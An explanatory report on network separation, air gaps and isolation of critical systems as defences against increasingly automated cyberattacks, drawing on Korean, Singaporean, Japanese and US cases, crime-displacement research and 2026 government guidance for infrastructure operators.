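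Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, thinks separation has helped stop intruders from spreading to critical financial systems. In *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026), he recommends different levels of separation for different systems instead of scrapping it, and warns that every new outside connection gives hackers another opportunity. He wants the pace of change to depend on each firm's controls, not on a deadline. Others who favour the rule say firms should first take care of neglected web pages for loan agents and staff. The finding that nearly a quarter of firms had basic deficiencies supports this view, since a firm that doesn't install patches may not replace separation with anything better.

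The two sides are partly talking about different connections. The exemption lets a bank connect out to an AI provider it has chosen, while the October attackers came in through pages that anyone on the internet could load. A bank can allow the first and block the second, and some did something like this after the attacks. Busan blocked its affected page, and Hana cut outside access to its sales-support system and planned to use AI to check the services it still exposed.

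An outgoing link sends the bank's code to a provider, which may suffer a breach, and an intruder already inside might use the link to send data out. Huh Se-kyung of the Financial Security Institute argues that firms must therefore stop trusting users just because they are inside the network, and keep checking what they do. At the same conference, a consultant advised firms to plan the change over three to five years (이, 2026, *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제*). The government's task force has until March to write the plan, which leaves little time to test whether the replacement works.

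### Singapore's civil servants and SingHealth

Singapore's government announced in June 2016 that it would remove internet access from about 100,000 civil servants' work computers by May 2017. Staff could still browse on separate terminals or their own phones. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong, who had tried the arrangement first, conceded it would slow daily work but considered it necessary.

If each of the 100,000 civil servants lost a hypothetical five minutes a day to delays, the total would be about 8,300 hours a day, the working time of more than 1,000 full-time employees.

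The policy did not cover public hospitals. In August 2017 attackers infected a workstation at SingHealth, the country's largest public healthcare group, probably through a phishing email. They spent about ten months working towards the patient database, then copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients between 27 June and 4 July 2018. They also took the medication records of about 160,000 of those patients, including the prime minister.

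Teo Chee Hean, then deputy prime minister, said that public healthcare could and should have had the same separation as the civil service, and that this would have disrupted the attack. This is plausible, because the attackers needed a way to control the infected computers and get the data out. However, the committee of inquiry, which reported in January 2019, also found failings that had nothing to do with staff browsing the web. An unneeded network connection between hospital servers and the patient database had stayed open. Some staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks before the theft, and those responsible did not respond in time. The committee judged that the attackers were skilled but that their success was not inevitable. Better maintenance or a prompt report might also have stopped them.

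The health ministry cut internet access across public healthcare within days of disclosing the theft in July 2018. Patients waited longer for consultations and test results, and clinics had delays with insurance claims. The committee later recommended weighing separation against other ways of browsing safely. The ministry planned to test one alternative, a virtual browser, which opens web pages on a separate server and sends staff only a picture of the page. Losing the connection evidently disrupted clinics, which check insurance and laboratory results online all day, more than offices that mostly write documents.

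That same January, Singapore disclosed a leak that no browsing rule would have prevented. Details of 14,200 people with HIV had appeared online, and the ministry believed that a doctor with authorised access to the registry had mishandled the data years earlier.

### Japan's municipal networks

In May 2015, employees of the Japan Pension Service opened infected email attachments, and attackers copied about 1.25 million records. The core pension system was not connected to the internet, but staff had copied records from it to a file server on the office network, which was. As in the Korean breaches, the attackers did not break into the protected system but took its data from somewhere easier to reach.

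Shortly before Japan introduced My Number, a national identification number for taxes and benefits, the internal affairs ministry asked the roughly 1,700 municipalities that would handle it to divide their computers into three networks. One held resident records and My Number data, another served internal administration and connected local governments to one another, and the third connected to the internet. Prefectures set up shared, monitored gateways so that small towns did not have to guard their own. The national government set aside about 25 billion yen (roughly $210 million at the time) to help pay for this.

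When the ministry reviewed the arrangement in 2020, it reported a large fall in security incidents but also less efficient work. Staff had to move between screens or machines, and clean email attachments before bringing them inside. They also struggled to use cloud services, and to work from home during the Covid-19 pandemic. The ministry then allowed municipalities to put staff's everyday computers on the internet side if they added stronger monitoring, while keeping systems with My Number data separate.

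The fall in incidents is the most direct official evidence from any of the three countries that separation works, but it is hard to interpret. The shared gateways and their monitoring arrived at the same time as separation and could have caused much of the fall. Separation may also have reduced the number of harmless infections that staff reported without changing the chance of a serious breach.

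Staff and contractors still had to carry data between systems. In June 2022, after an evening out drinking, a contractor's employee lost a bag containing a USB drive with the personal data of all 460,000 or so residents of Amagasaki. He had copied the data for work at a call centre in another city, while an internet attacker would have had to get through three networks to reach the same file. The bag turned up two days later and the city found no sign of a leak.

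### What the comparisons can show

South Korea and Japan separated their networks after serious breaches. Singapore did the same in public healthcare, but its civil service separation did not follow a serious breach. When a rule is introduced after a breach, the following years tend to look better even if the rule has no effect. For example, if a sector has a 1 in 10 chance of a major breach every year with or without the rule, the chance of five years without one is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A government could then point to those five years as a success even though the rule did nothing.

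The record also leaves out attacks that separation prevented. South Korea's rule may have stopped many intruders who infected an office computer but could not reach the separated systems, and nobody would have announced those failed attacks. The rule applied to the whole sector, so there is no similar group of Korean banks without it.

Comparing systems within the banks is more useful, because the same staff and budget looked after core banking and the other systems in the same week. Attackers got into loan-agent and sales systems at the four banks, and there is no public sign that they reached core banking. This fits the premise that separation puts systems out of attackers' reach. But Park's account suggests that the attackers mostly didn't try the core systems, so the October attacks did not test how strong the barrier was. They showed that a barrier around the core makes attackers look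 for data elsewhere in the same firm.

Comparing exempt banks with the rest is even less informative. Of the five largest banks, Shinhan, Hana and Woori had exemptions in October, and Shinhan and Hana suffered leaks. Of the two without exemptions, KB Kookmin suffered a leak and NongHyup did not. Woori also had the advantage of a warning, since *신한·KB, 고객 앱 아닌 업무망서 뚫렸다…은행권 '보안 비상'* (이, 2026) reports that Woori checked and blocked suspicious addresses as soon as it learned of the breaches at Shinhan and KB Kookmin. The regulator had also chosen firms for exemption based on their security and AI skills, so even if the exempt firms had clearly done better, the selection could have been the reason.

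The groups are also too small to compare. The 37 breached firms were about 6.4% of the 580 that the regulator chose to inspect. At that rate, ten exempt firms would have 0.6 breaches on average, as would ten similar firms without exemptions, so one breach in one group and none in the other would be almost no evidence that exemptions affect risk. Larger rounds of exemptions would help, especially if the regulator picked at random among applicants that met its standard and compared the firms it picked with the rest. It would also need to count failed attacks and intrusions caught early, because these are far more common than leaks.

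## Whether attackers move on to other victims

The argument for moving to air-gapped and on-premise computing also depends on the assumption that the risk an organisation removes does not pass to others. Attackers who meet a barrier can redirect their attack in three ways.

- By route: the dairy cuts its pasteurising line off the network, so the attacker hides something harmful in an update from the equipment maker.
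- By target: the attacker can't reach the dairy and breaks into a cheese factory.
- By kind of harm: the dairy takes its customer records offline, so the attacker, with no data to steal, locks its online shop.

An attack that changes route or kind of harm still costs the dairy, so the dairy has its own reason to prepare for both.

### What happens with ordinary crime

Criminologists have long checked whether burglary or car theft rises nearby after somebody adds locks, lights or cameras. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, with 574 observations of possible side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations, and in 27% the benefit spread beyond what the project had protected. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

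These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or its opposite, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer.

Displacement is probably more common in computing than in burglary, though this is an inference. A burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another and learn when its residents are out, while an AI agent that gets no answer from one address can try the next within seconds.

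### Hidden and visible protection

Protection may help or harm other potential victims depending on whether criminals can see it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that helps police find it after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so every car becomes riskier to steal. Where Lojack was available, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state, and other crimes did not change appreciably. The people who installed it got less than 10% of the total benefit. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car theft fell 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack was introduced, though other causes may have contributed.

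Ayres and Levitt contrast this with barbed wire and deadbolts, which thieves can see and which may send them to unprotected homes. In a later Mexican programme with the same tracker, thieves knew which cars to avoid, because Ford fitted it to selected new models in four states and its dealers advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the tracker rose by about 22 a year, so nearly a fifth of the avoided thefts moved to those states. He found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, which suggests that many of them wanted parts for particular cars.

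Disconnecting a firm works like the advertised tracker. An attacker finds out at once that they can't connect, loses nothing by trying, and moves on to another target. The dairy's air gap doesn't make attacking the cheese factory any riskier. If the Mexican pattern carries over, the firms most exposed to displaced attacks are those with the same equipment or software as the firm that disconnected, because the attacker's tools already work on them.

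Monitoring that outsiders can't see is closer to the hidden tracker. Suppose a third of the connected dairies have monitoring that always notices an intruder, and attackers can't tell which ones. A gang that breaks into eight dairies has a 96% chance of hitting at least one that is monitored (1 − (2/3)^8). That victim can then pass on what it learned about the gang's tools, which helps dairies that have no monitoring.

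### The opportunist

Many criminals don't care whom they attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from targeted ones, which take work on each victim. In a talk described in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley, a Microsoft researcher, said that with scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible".

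When the dairy disconnects, it benefits, and an opportunistic attacker loses nothing by dropping it. Whether total harm falls depends on what limits the attacker. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 connected dairies have an opening that a gang could use, and the gang has enough people to carry out eight attacks a year. If half the dairies disconnect, about 20 openings remain, so the gang still carries out eight attacks, all on the dairies that stayed connected. But if AI agents do so much of the work that the gang can attack every dairy with an opening, disconnecting half the dairies cuts the number of attacks from 40 to about 20.

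| Gang's capacity | Break-ins a year, all connected | Break-ins a year, half disconnected | Yearly risk for a connected dairy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight attacks | 8 | 8 | Rises from 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Unlimited | 40 | 20 | Stays at 4% |

Cheap AI labour therefore makes things much worse for the connected dairies, but it also means that disconnecting no longer shifts attacks onto other victims. An attacker with ample capacity doesn't have to choose between victims, so it would attack the cheese factory anyway. In the bottom row, disconnection prevents 20 break-ins without raising anyone else's risk.

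Break-ins would fall less if the best-run dairies were the ones that disconnected, because they have fewer openings. If the 500 dairies that disconnected had only 10 of the 40 openings, break-ins in the bottom row would fall to 30 instead of 20.

Criminals today are probably between the two rows. Agents can do much of the breaking in, but people still choose the victims, supervise the agents and collect the money. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), from a company that helps victims respond to extortion, describes gangs paying outsiders for network access, data storage and call centres that harass victims. Those costs limit how many victims a gang can handle. As agents take over this work too, displacement between victims should weaken, but this is a prediction from the model, and nobody has measured it.

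### Small firms that were not worth the trouble

Cheap labour also changes which firms are worth a targeted attack. In Herley's account, attackers who must work on each victim have to pick the few with unusually high value and ignore everyone else, which helps explain why so many careless people come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of somebody's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

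Suppose a tailored attack on the dairy works one time in 20 and earns $40,000 when it succeeds. Each attempt is worth $2,000 on average, so nobody would spend $10,000 of a skilled person's time on it. If an agent can make the attempt for $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in AISI's Zero Energy test, the gang makes about $1,800 per attempt on average. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that agents will make attacks on such long-ignored systems profitable even if most attempts fail. Koch expects in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) that automated campaigns will reach small and mid-sized companies that once seemed too small to justify the effort. Both arguments are based on economics and earlier studies, not on counts of attacks on small firms.

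If they are right, small firms will face more attacks whether or not large ones disconnect. People could then easily blame the rise on large firms disconnecting when cheap labour had caused it.

### The attacker who wants one victim

When a route closes, an attacker set on a particular organisation looks for people, suppliers and equipment that can still get in, rather than moving on to another victim. Attackers infected five other organisations to reach Natanz, and others took Korean bank customers' data through systems that the banks had opened to outside loan agents.

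Criminals have begun to use bribery and deception to get into well-defended firms. Coveware reports that the Medusa ransomware gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a ransom payment for access through his work computer. Coveware thinks that the gangs' opportunistic methods had failed against large companies with good patching, and that bribes and deception are often the only way into such networks. Its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a group called Silent Ransom, whose members posed as IT staff, walked into law offices and persuaded employees to let them use their computers. An air gap does not protect an isolated machine from a visitor whom staff allow to use it.

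The same report describes a June 2026 break-in at Klue, a software company, that gave attackers millions of sales records belonging to its customers, who may have had excellent defences of their own. Somebody reportedly paid a ransom to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group had kept samples and the victims' names.

Agents make it much easier to search for an indirect route. Suppose a power company has 200 suppliers, each with a 2% chance of having an opening that an attacker can use. A team with time to examine ten of them has an 18% chance of finding one, while agents that examine all 200 have a 98% chance. The attacker would still need someone to carry the attack across the power company's air gap, which may take months. But displacement by route can also harm the supplier, which suffers a break-in it might have escaped if the power company had been easier to attack directly.

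### What extortion gangs have done

The clearest shift in cybercrime has been from one kind of harm to another. Once firms had better backups, they could restore locked files without paying. Gangs responded by also stealing data and threatening to publish it, according to Coveware. Victims then learned that paying gangs not to publish data achieves little. The share of victims who paid in cases of data theft alone fell to 19% in the third quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

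SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports Coveware's view that gangs may now go back to locking systems. The evidence so far is mixed. Coveware saw fewer cases reach encryption in the second quarter of 2026, while Sophos found that attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in its 2026 survey, up from 50% a year earlier. For the dairy, isolating the customer database would make data theft harder but leave the office computers open to ransomware. Locking those could stop deliveries, as it did at Colonial Pipeline.

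Evidence that gangs move between victims of different sizes is weaker. After US authorities disrupted several ransomware groups in mid-2021, the FBI saw some of them turn from large, prominent organisations to mid-sized ones to attract less scrutiny. They were responding to police pressure, not to better defences. *2021 Trends Show Increased Globalized Threat of Ransomware*, a joint advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and American and British agencies, also reports that Australia and Britain saw attacks on organisations of all sizes throughout the year.

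More recent figures conflict. The median size of victims in Coveware's cases rose from 362 employees in the third quarter of 2025 to 750 in the second quarter of 2026. But the National CIO Review's *Cyber Extortion Picks Up Pace* reports that the share of victims earning over $100 million fell from 13.9% to 9.5%. Help Net Security's *Ransomware attackers are zeroing in on mid-market companies* describes an analysis of 13,336 incidents by the security company Black Kite. The share of victims with revenue of $10 million to $1 billion stayed between 72% and 75% from January 2023 to June 2026.

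These sources count different victims, and Black Kite's band is so wide that it would not reveal a move from $500 million companies to $50 million ones. The band's share of victims also stayed level while the number of victims grew. Black Kite's *Who Gets Hit* found 50% more mid-sized victims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Gangs attacking more firms of every size, as in the bottom row of the dairy table, could explain this pattern, but so could other causes. These figures don't identify which firms had disconnected, so they can't show whether disconnection moves attacks to other firms.

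Attackers seldom stop altogether when police disrupt their gangs. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* finds that members of a disrupted group join surviving groups. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 68% to 57% between early 2024 and late 2025, then rose to 71% in the first quarter of 2026.

### Those who stay connected

Large, well-funded organisations can best afford an air gap, with its spare controllers and round-the-clock staff. If they disconnect, the firms that attackers can still reach will on average be smaller and worse defended. Sophos found that only 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise predicts that small and foreign firms will suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered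 attacks, because security resources are so unequal. In a survey that Koch cites, 57% of small and mid-sized European businesses said a cybersecurity problem could well put them out of business.

An organisation that stays connected may still be able to keep out a large number of attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models an organisation with n defences, each of which fails with probability p. If N attackers each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attackers have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Having 25 such defences, two and a half times as many, would keep the chance that low against a million attackers, 200,000 times as many.

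The result depends on the defences failing independently, but one stolen administrator's password may get an attacker past several at once. Lohn also models attackers who learn from each failure, and finds that about 15 defences can hold off 100,000 of them if each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break and the defender notices 5% of attempts. Few dairies could run 15 defences themselves, so most would need to buy them from a provider that serves many customers.

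Organizations that disconnect might leave others less protected, because they would no longer help detect attacks. The State Department's staff discovered the 2023 theft from Exchange Online, and FireEye discovered the compromised SolarWinds updates. If either had been cut off from the systems under attack, the other victims would probably have learned of the attack later.

Security providers would lose income too. Suppose a monitoring service has fixed costs of $10 million, and 300 large customers pay $6 million of it while 700 small ones pay $4 million. If all the large customers leave, the average bill for a small customer would have to rise from about $5,700 to $14,300. This is an extreme case, because most organisations that isolate a system would keep others online and still pay to protect them.

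Withdrawal can also help organisations that stay connected. An attacker can't use a machine it can't reach as a base for attacking others, which is how the agents in Italy used the one they had breached. Fewer victims also means less ransom money to fund the next campaign. There are no figures for these benefits or for the harm from losing shared information, so it isn't clear which is larger. An isolated organisation can cheaply reduce that harm by exporting its logs through a data diode and reporting what it finds.

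## Isolating only the vital systems

Most organisations have a few machines whose failure would be far worse than any other. Isolating only those costs much less than isolating everything and lets most staff work as before. Several governments now recommend this to companies that supply power, water, transport and communications. Vaughan wants a permanent air gap for such systems, but the governments mainly want operators to be able to disconnect them in a crisis and keep them running without outside help.

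### Where the idea comes from

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the general case in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a 2014 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that digital systems make their users both more powerful and less safe. He proposed giving up some of the benefits in the systems that national security depends on. Owners could strip those systems down so that they do less and contain fewer flaws, or make them rely partly on people and non-digital parts.

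Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, turned a similar idea into a procedure called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. An operator first identifies the few failures it could not tolerate. Engineers then map the equipment involved, work out how an attacker could cause each failure, and change the design so that the attack no longer causes it. Sometimes they replace a digital link with a mechanical or hard-wired part.

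The dairy's worst failure is probably selling milk that its pasteurising line has not heated enough. A simple thermostat wired directly to a valve could send underheated milk back for another pass. An intruder who took over every controller could then stop production but could not get underheated milk into the bottles. The thermostat would also stop a dishonest operator at the keyboard from doing so, which an air gap would not.

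Being able to run systems manually helps in a similar way. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing breakers by hand.

### What CI Fortify asks of operators

CISA launched its CI Fortify initiative on 5 May 2026, according to *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, operators should assume that they can't trust their phone lines, internet connections or suppliers, and that attackers are already inside their operational technology. They should be able to disconnect that technology from suppliers and their own office networks, then run it safely for weeks or months. In case isolation fails, they should also back up important files and practise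 replacing equipment and working by hand.

CISA is giving priority to infrastructure that the military depends on, and it offers assessments to find what would stop an operator from isolating its vital systems, MeriTalk reports. According to TechInformed, CISA has also asked equipment makers to look for contract and licence terms that get in the way. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds that some recovery procedures depend on a licensing server, which an isolated plant may be unable to reach.

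On 28 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and American, British and Canadian agencies published more detailed advice, which distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physical separation means that vital systems share no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect vital systems and keep operating.

The dairy's pasteurising line might have its own switches and servers but still send readings to the office over one cable, so it would be physically separate but not isolated. The dairy could isolate the line by unplugging the cable, provided the line could still heat milk without it. If the line's settings were stored on an office server, unplugging the cable could stop production.

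The agencies set out six planning steps, which the list applies to an invented waterworks serving 20,000 people.

1. Identify the vital systems. The waterworks lists its pumps, its chlorine dosing and the controllers that run them, but not billing.
2. Identify the critical customers and set a target for them. It decides that in a crisis the hospital, the fire service and every household must share 2 million litres a day instead of the usual 5 million.
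3. Group systems by how critical and how exposed they are. Chlorine dosing goes in a more protected group than the sensors at remote tanks.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems. The map includes the modem that the pump maker uses for repairs.
5. Build separation and isolation points. The waterworks buys separate switches and chooses where to disconnect.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it. Staff keep a paper copy, because they may not be able to open the file.

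Building the isolation points may take the most work, because control systems often rely on office services that nobody thinks of as part of the plant. If the controllers check operators' passwords on an office server, disconnecting the office locks the operators out of the pumps. Control systems may also get the time from the internet or keep backups on shared storage. The agencies advise testing all the vital systems together, since testing only one may miss such dependencies.

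### Disconnecting in stages

A company can disconnect its systems gradually. The agencies illustrate this with a fictitious electricity transmission company that does so in five stages as the threat grows. The right-hand column adds what the company would probably still have at each stage.

| Stage | What the company cuts | What it still has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Access to control systems for staff working elsewhere | Remote control from its own offices |
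| 2 | Remote access from its own premises | Data passing between the office and control networks |
| 3 | All links between control systems and other company networks | Links to other companies' control systems |
| 4 | Its less important links to those companies | The few links that keep the grid coordinated |
| 5 | Everything else | Its own control room and substations |

The company should choose the trigger for each stage in advance. A sensitive trigger gives more protection but means more days of awkward working. If the company moved to stage 3 for 30 days after every official warning, four warnings a year would keep it there for about a third of the year. Companies that can isolate with little disruption can act on weak warnings, which is a good reason to practise.

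Isolating on demand works only if the operator acts in time. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often move through trusted connections or stolen credentials well before any crisis response begins. The ConnectWise attackers sometimes gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. An operator that needs a day to agree that the threat is serious may disconnect its systems after the intruder is already inside.

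Disconnecting a system after an intruder has got in ends the intruder's live control but doesn't undo changes already made. According to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said that by July CISA had confirmed cases in which attackers disabled safety shutdowns while operators' screens looked normal. An operator in that position would need a clean copy of the controllers' programs and a way to check the equipment by eye.

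### The attacks on water utilities

On 7 April 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced a joint federal warning about attacks by groups affiliated with Iran (EPA, 2026). It called the threat urgent, and some of the attacks had already disrupted equipment at water and wastewater systems. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, they shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant. For a time the city had only the water in its tower, and it asked residents to use less for a few hours. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost communications with its water equipment, but crews kept the system running with no effect on water quality.

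Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and changed their settings so that operators lost the ability to monitor or control them. Some utilities lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and some had flooding. The damage depended partly on whether staff could switch to running the equipment by hand.

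CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. Many had a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so attackers targeted roughly one in 500 that month. The rate among exposed systems must have been higher, but nobody has published how many were exposed.

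Official accounts of the harm differ. In its alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. In August, however, it said the attacks had caused no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA may have set a high bar for "significant".

US officials said intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, but investigators had not ruled out somebody imitating Iranian methods, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems*.

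Permanent isolation would very probably have prevented the intrusions that CISA and the FBI describe, because the attackers needed to reach the controllers over the internet. A cheaper change would probably have stopped most of them too. Both agencies told utilities to take controllers off the public internet, but allowed remote access through a protected gateway. American University also recommends gateways, several login checks, and separating control networks from email.

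Isolation on demand would have depended on timing. A utility that disconnected after the April warning would have been operating in isolation for 110 days when the attackers reached Minnesota. The FBI, CISA and other agencies issued another warning only days before the attack, which left little time to disconnect for a utility that had not already planned and practised it.

CISA warned that operators, suppliers or installers had fitted modems that might not appear in any records, and told even well-run utilities to check for them. A waterworks with an unrecorded modem would have stayed exposed even after disconnecting every link on its map.

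These attacks are better evidence about exposed controllers than about AI agents. Neither the FBI nor CISA mentioned AI in its July alert. But in August, five federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-assisted scripts to find and target vulnerable Siemens controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*.

Isolating a utility's systems also can't protect its suppliers. Attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control equipment to water utilities. Calderone worries that attackers could use AI to turn stolen designs and customers' configurations into tools for attacking particular equipment. Isolation would make a customer harder to attack with such tools, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft from Micro-Comm.

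Small utilities may struggle to do even basic work. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes rural utilities as among the country's most vulnerable infrastructure operators. In November a new group was helping them find resources. Such help may do more for Braham than a plan for months of isolation, since a small town may have nobody to write the plan.

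### What running cut off costs

The agencies list several risks of their own advice. Isolated systems fall behind on patches, outside specialists can see less of what happens in them, and staff carry more removable drives that may be infected. Cutting the links between systems also forces people to do by hand what computers did before. These problems last only as long as the isolation, so an operator who isolates for a month avoids most of the patching delay of a permanent air gap.

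Manual work could be the hardest to sustain. Suppose the invented waterworks has 12 pumping stations, and someone has to check each one every four hours. If a visit takes half an hour including the drive, the checks add up to 36 hours of work a day, which would take more than six full-time employees. A small utility might manage for a weekend by cancelling leave, but not for three months without hiring or borrowing people, and in a national crisis its neighbours would want the same people.

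Hurried security changes can cause outages too. In December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, changed its systems to protect customers from a newly published flaw. By its own account, the change broke about 28% of its web traffic for around 25 minutes. Cloudflare had sent the change to its whole network within seconds, without trying it on a small part first. Singapore also caused delays when it hastily cut its clinics' internet access.

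An operator that disconnects in a panic risks a similar failure in equipment that is much harder to restart. Suppose an untested disconnection has a 10% chance of stopping the waterworks for a day, and testing cuts that to 1%. If one warning in 20 comes before a real attack, the 20 disconnections needed to avoid one attack would cause an average of two outages without testing and 0.2 with it. Without testing, the waterworks might be better off ignoring the warnings, unless the attack would do more damage than two day-long outages.

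### Sites that need a link

Some vital systems can't work alone. A power grid has substations spread over hundreds of kilometres, and other operators need to coordinate with it. The agencies accept that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for every site, or for services that customers reach over the internet. A company that owns its cables can reserve some fibres for vital systems. If it has to use a telephone company's network, it should treat that network as hostile and use a separate device to encrypt everything it sends.

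Encryption stops someone on the telephone company's network from reading messages or slipping in false commands. It can't stop them from cutting the line, so the operator also needs a plan for losing the connection. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says that while testing unreleased models, each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these were no immediate threat to the public.

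Some operators will at first separate networks only by software settings on shared equipment. The agencies consider this minimally effective and accept it only as a temporary measure. In its notice about the joint advice, CISA (2026) calls physical isolation the most "risk-effective" solution. Operators who can't isolate their systems physically should harden the boundary around their control systems and be able to rebuild those systems quickly.

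### One-way links

A data diode lets an isolated system keep sending out information. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back. The dairy's line could continuously send temperatures to a monitoring company, and an attacker who took over that company would still have no path to the line. This partly addresses the agencies' worry about losing outside visibility.

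A data diode that only lets data out protects a system from outside commands, which suits a pasteurising line or a power plant. One that only lets data in allows a secret network to receive files while stopping anyone from sending secrets out through it, but harmful software could still arrive with the files.

Diodes also cause problems. Many programs wait for a reply before they send more data, and a diode blocks the reply. The agencies warn that a badly installed diode can therefore disrupt operations, and they tell operators to get expert help. An outward diode can't bring in patches or let a technician make repairs remotely. It also transmits false readings as well as true ones, so an intruder who had falsified the line's temperatures would deceive the monitoring company too.

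An operator that needs traffic in both directions can use a cross-domain solution, a checkpoint that inspects what passes between networks. It is less restrictive than a diode, but its security depends on the inspection working.

### Offline backups

Organisations that have to stay connected can get some of the benefit of isolation by keeping offline backups. These are copies of files that no computer on the network can reach, for example on a drive in a locked cupboard, so a ransomware gang that breaks into the network can't lock them.

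Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) asked 1,214 organisations how they had recovered data that attackers encrypted. Of these, 66% used backups and 48% paid a ransom and got data back, so at least 14% did both. Recovery cost ransomware victims in the survey an average of $1.7 million, not counting any ransom.

Whether attackers compromise the backups seems to matter a great deal. Sophos surveyed 2,974 ransomware victims in early 2024. Those whose backups were compromised were almost twice as likely to pay the ransom, and their recovery bills were eight times higher. Their median ransom demand was $2.3 million, against $1 million for the others. Sophos sells security products, and it acknowledges that weaker security in general may explain part of the difference.

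*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) covers 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, using records from the Dutch police and an incident-response firm. There too, victims with fully recoverable backups paid much less often. An earlier analysis of 481 Dutch attacks found such victims up to 27.4 times less likely to pay, according to the University of Twente. Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* reports that the researchers recommend offline backups. Organisations that keep good backups probably do other things well too, so buying a backup drive wouldn't by itself reduce payments that much.

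Backups don't help when the gang's threat is to publish stolen data. In the Twente analysis, data theft didn't change how often victims paid, but victims who paid after a theft paid up to 5.5 times as much. The dairy therefore needs to keep thieves out of its customer database as well as back it up.

A copy may also contain the intruder's changes, and the FBI tells utilities to check for this before restoring one. If the dairy keeps its last four weekly copies of the database, the oldest will predate the typical intrusion in Mandiant's data, which went unnoticed for two weeks, but not one by a spy who stays hidden for months. The pasteurising line is easier to protect, because engineers rarely change its controllers' programs. The dairy can store a copy after each approved change and restore the latest one without losing anything, even if it is two years old.

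### A power plant, a hospital and an online retailer

How much an organisation should isolate depends on what it would lose by disconnecting and how much harm an attacker could do if it stayed connected. The table gives a judgement for three kinds of organisation.

| Organisation | Isolate permanently | Isolate on demand | Keep connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power plant | Turbine controls and safety systems, with readings leaving through a diode | Links to the grid operator | Email, payroll, website |
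| Hospital | Controls for medical gases and emergency power | Patient records, scanners and laboratory systems | Appointment booking, insurance claims |
| Online retailer | Backup copies | Warehouse machinery | The shop, payments and delivery bookings |

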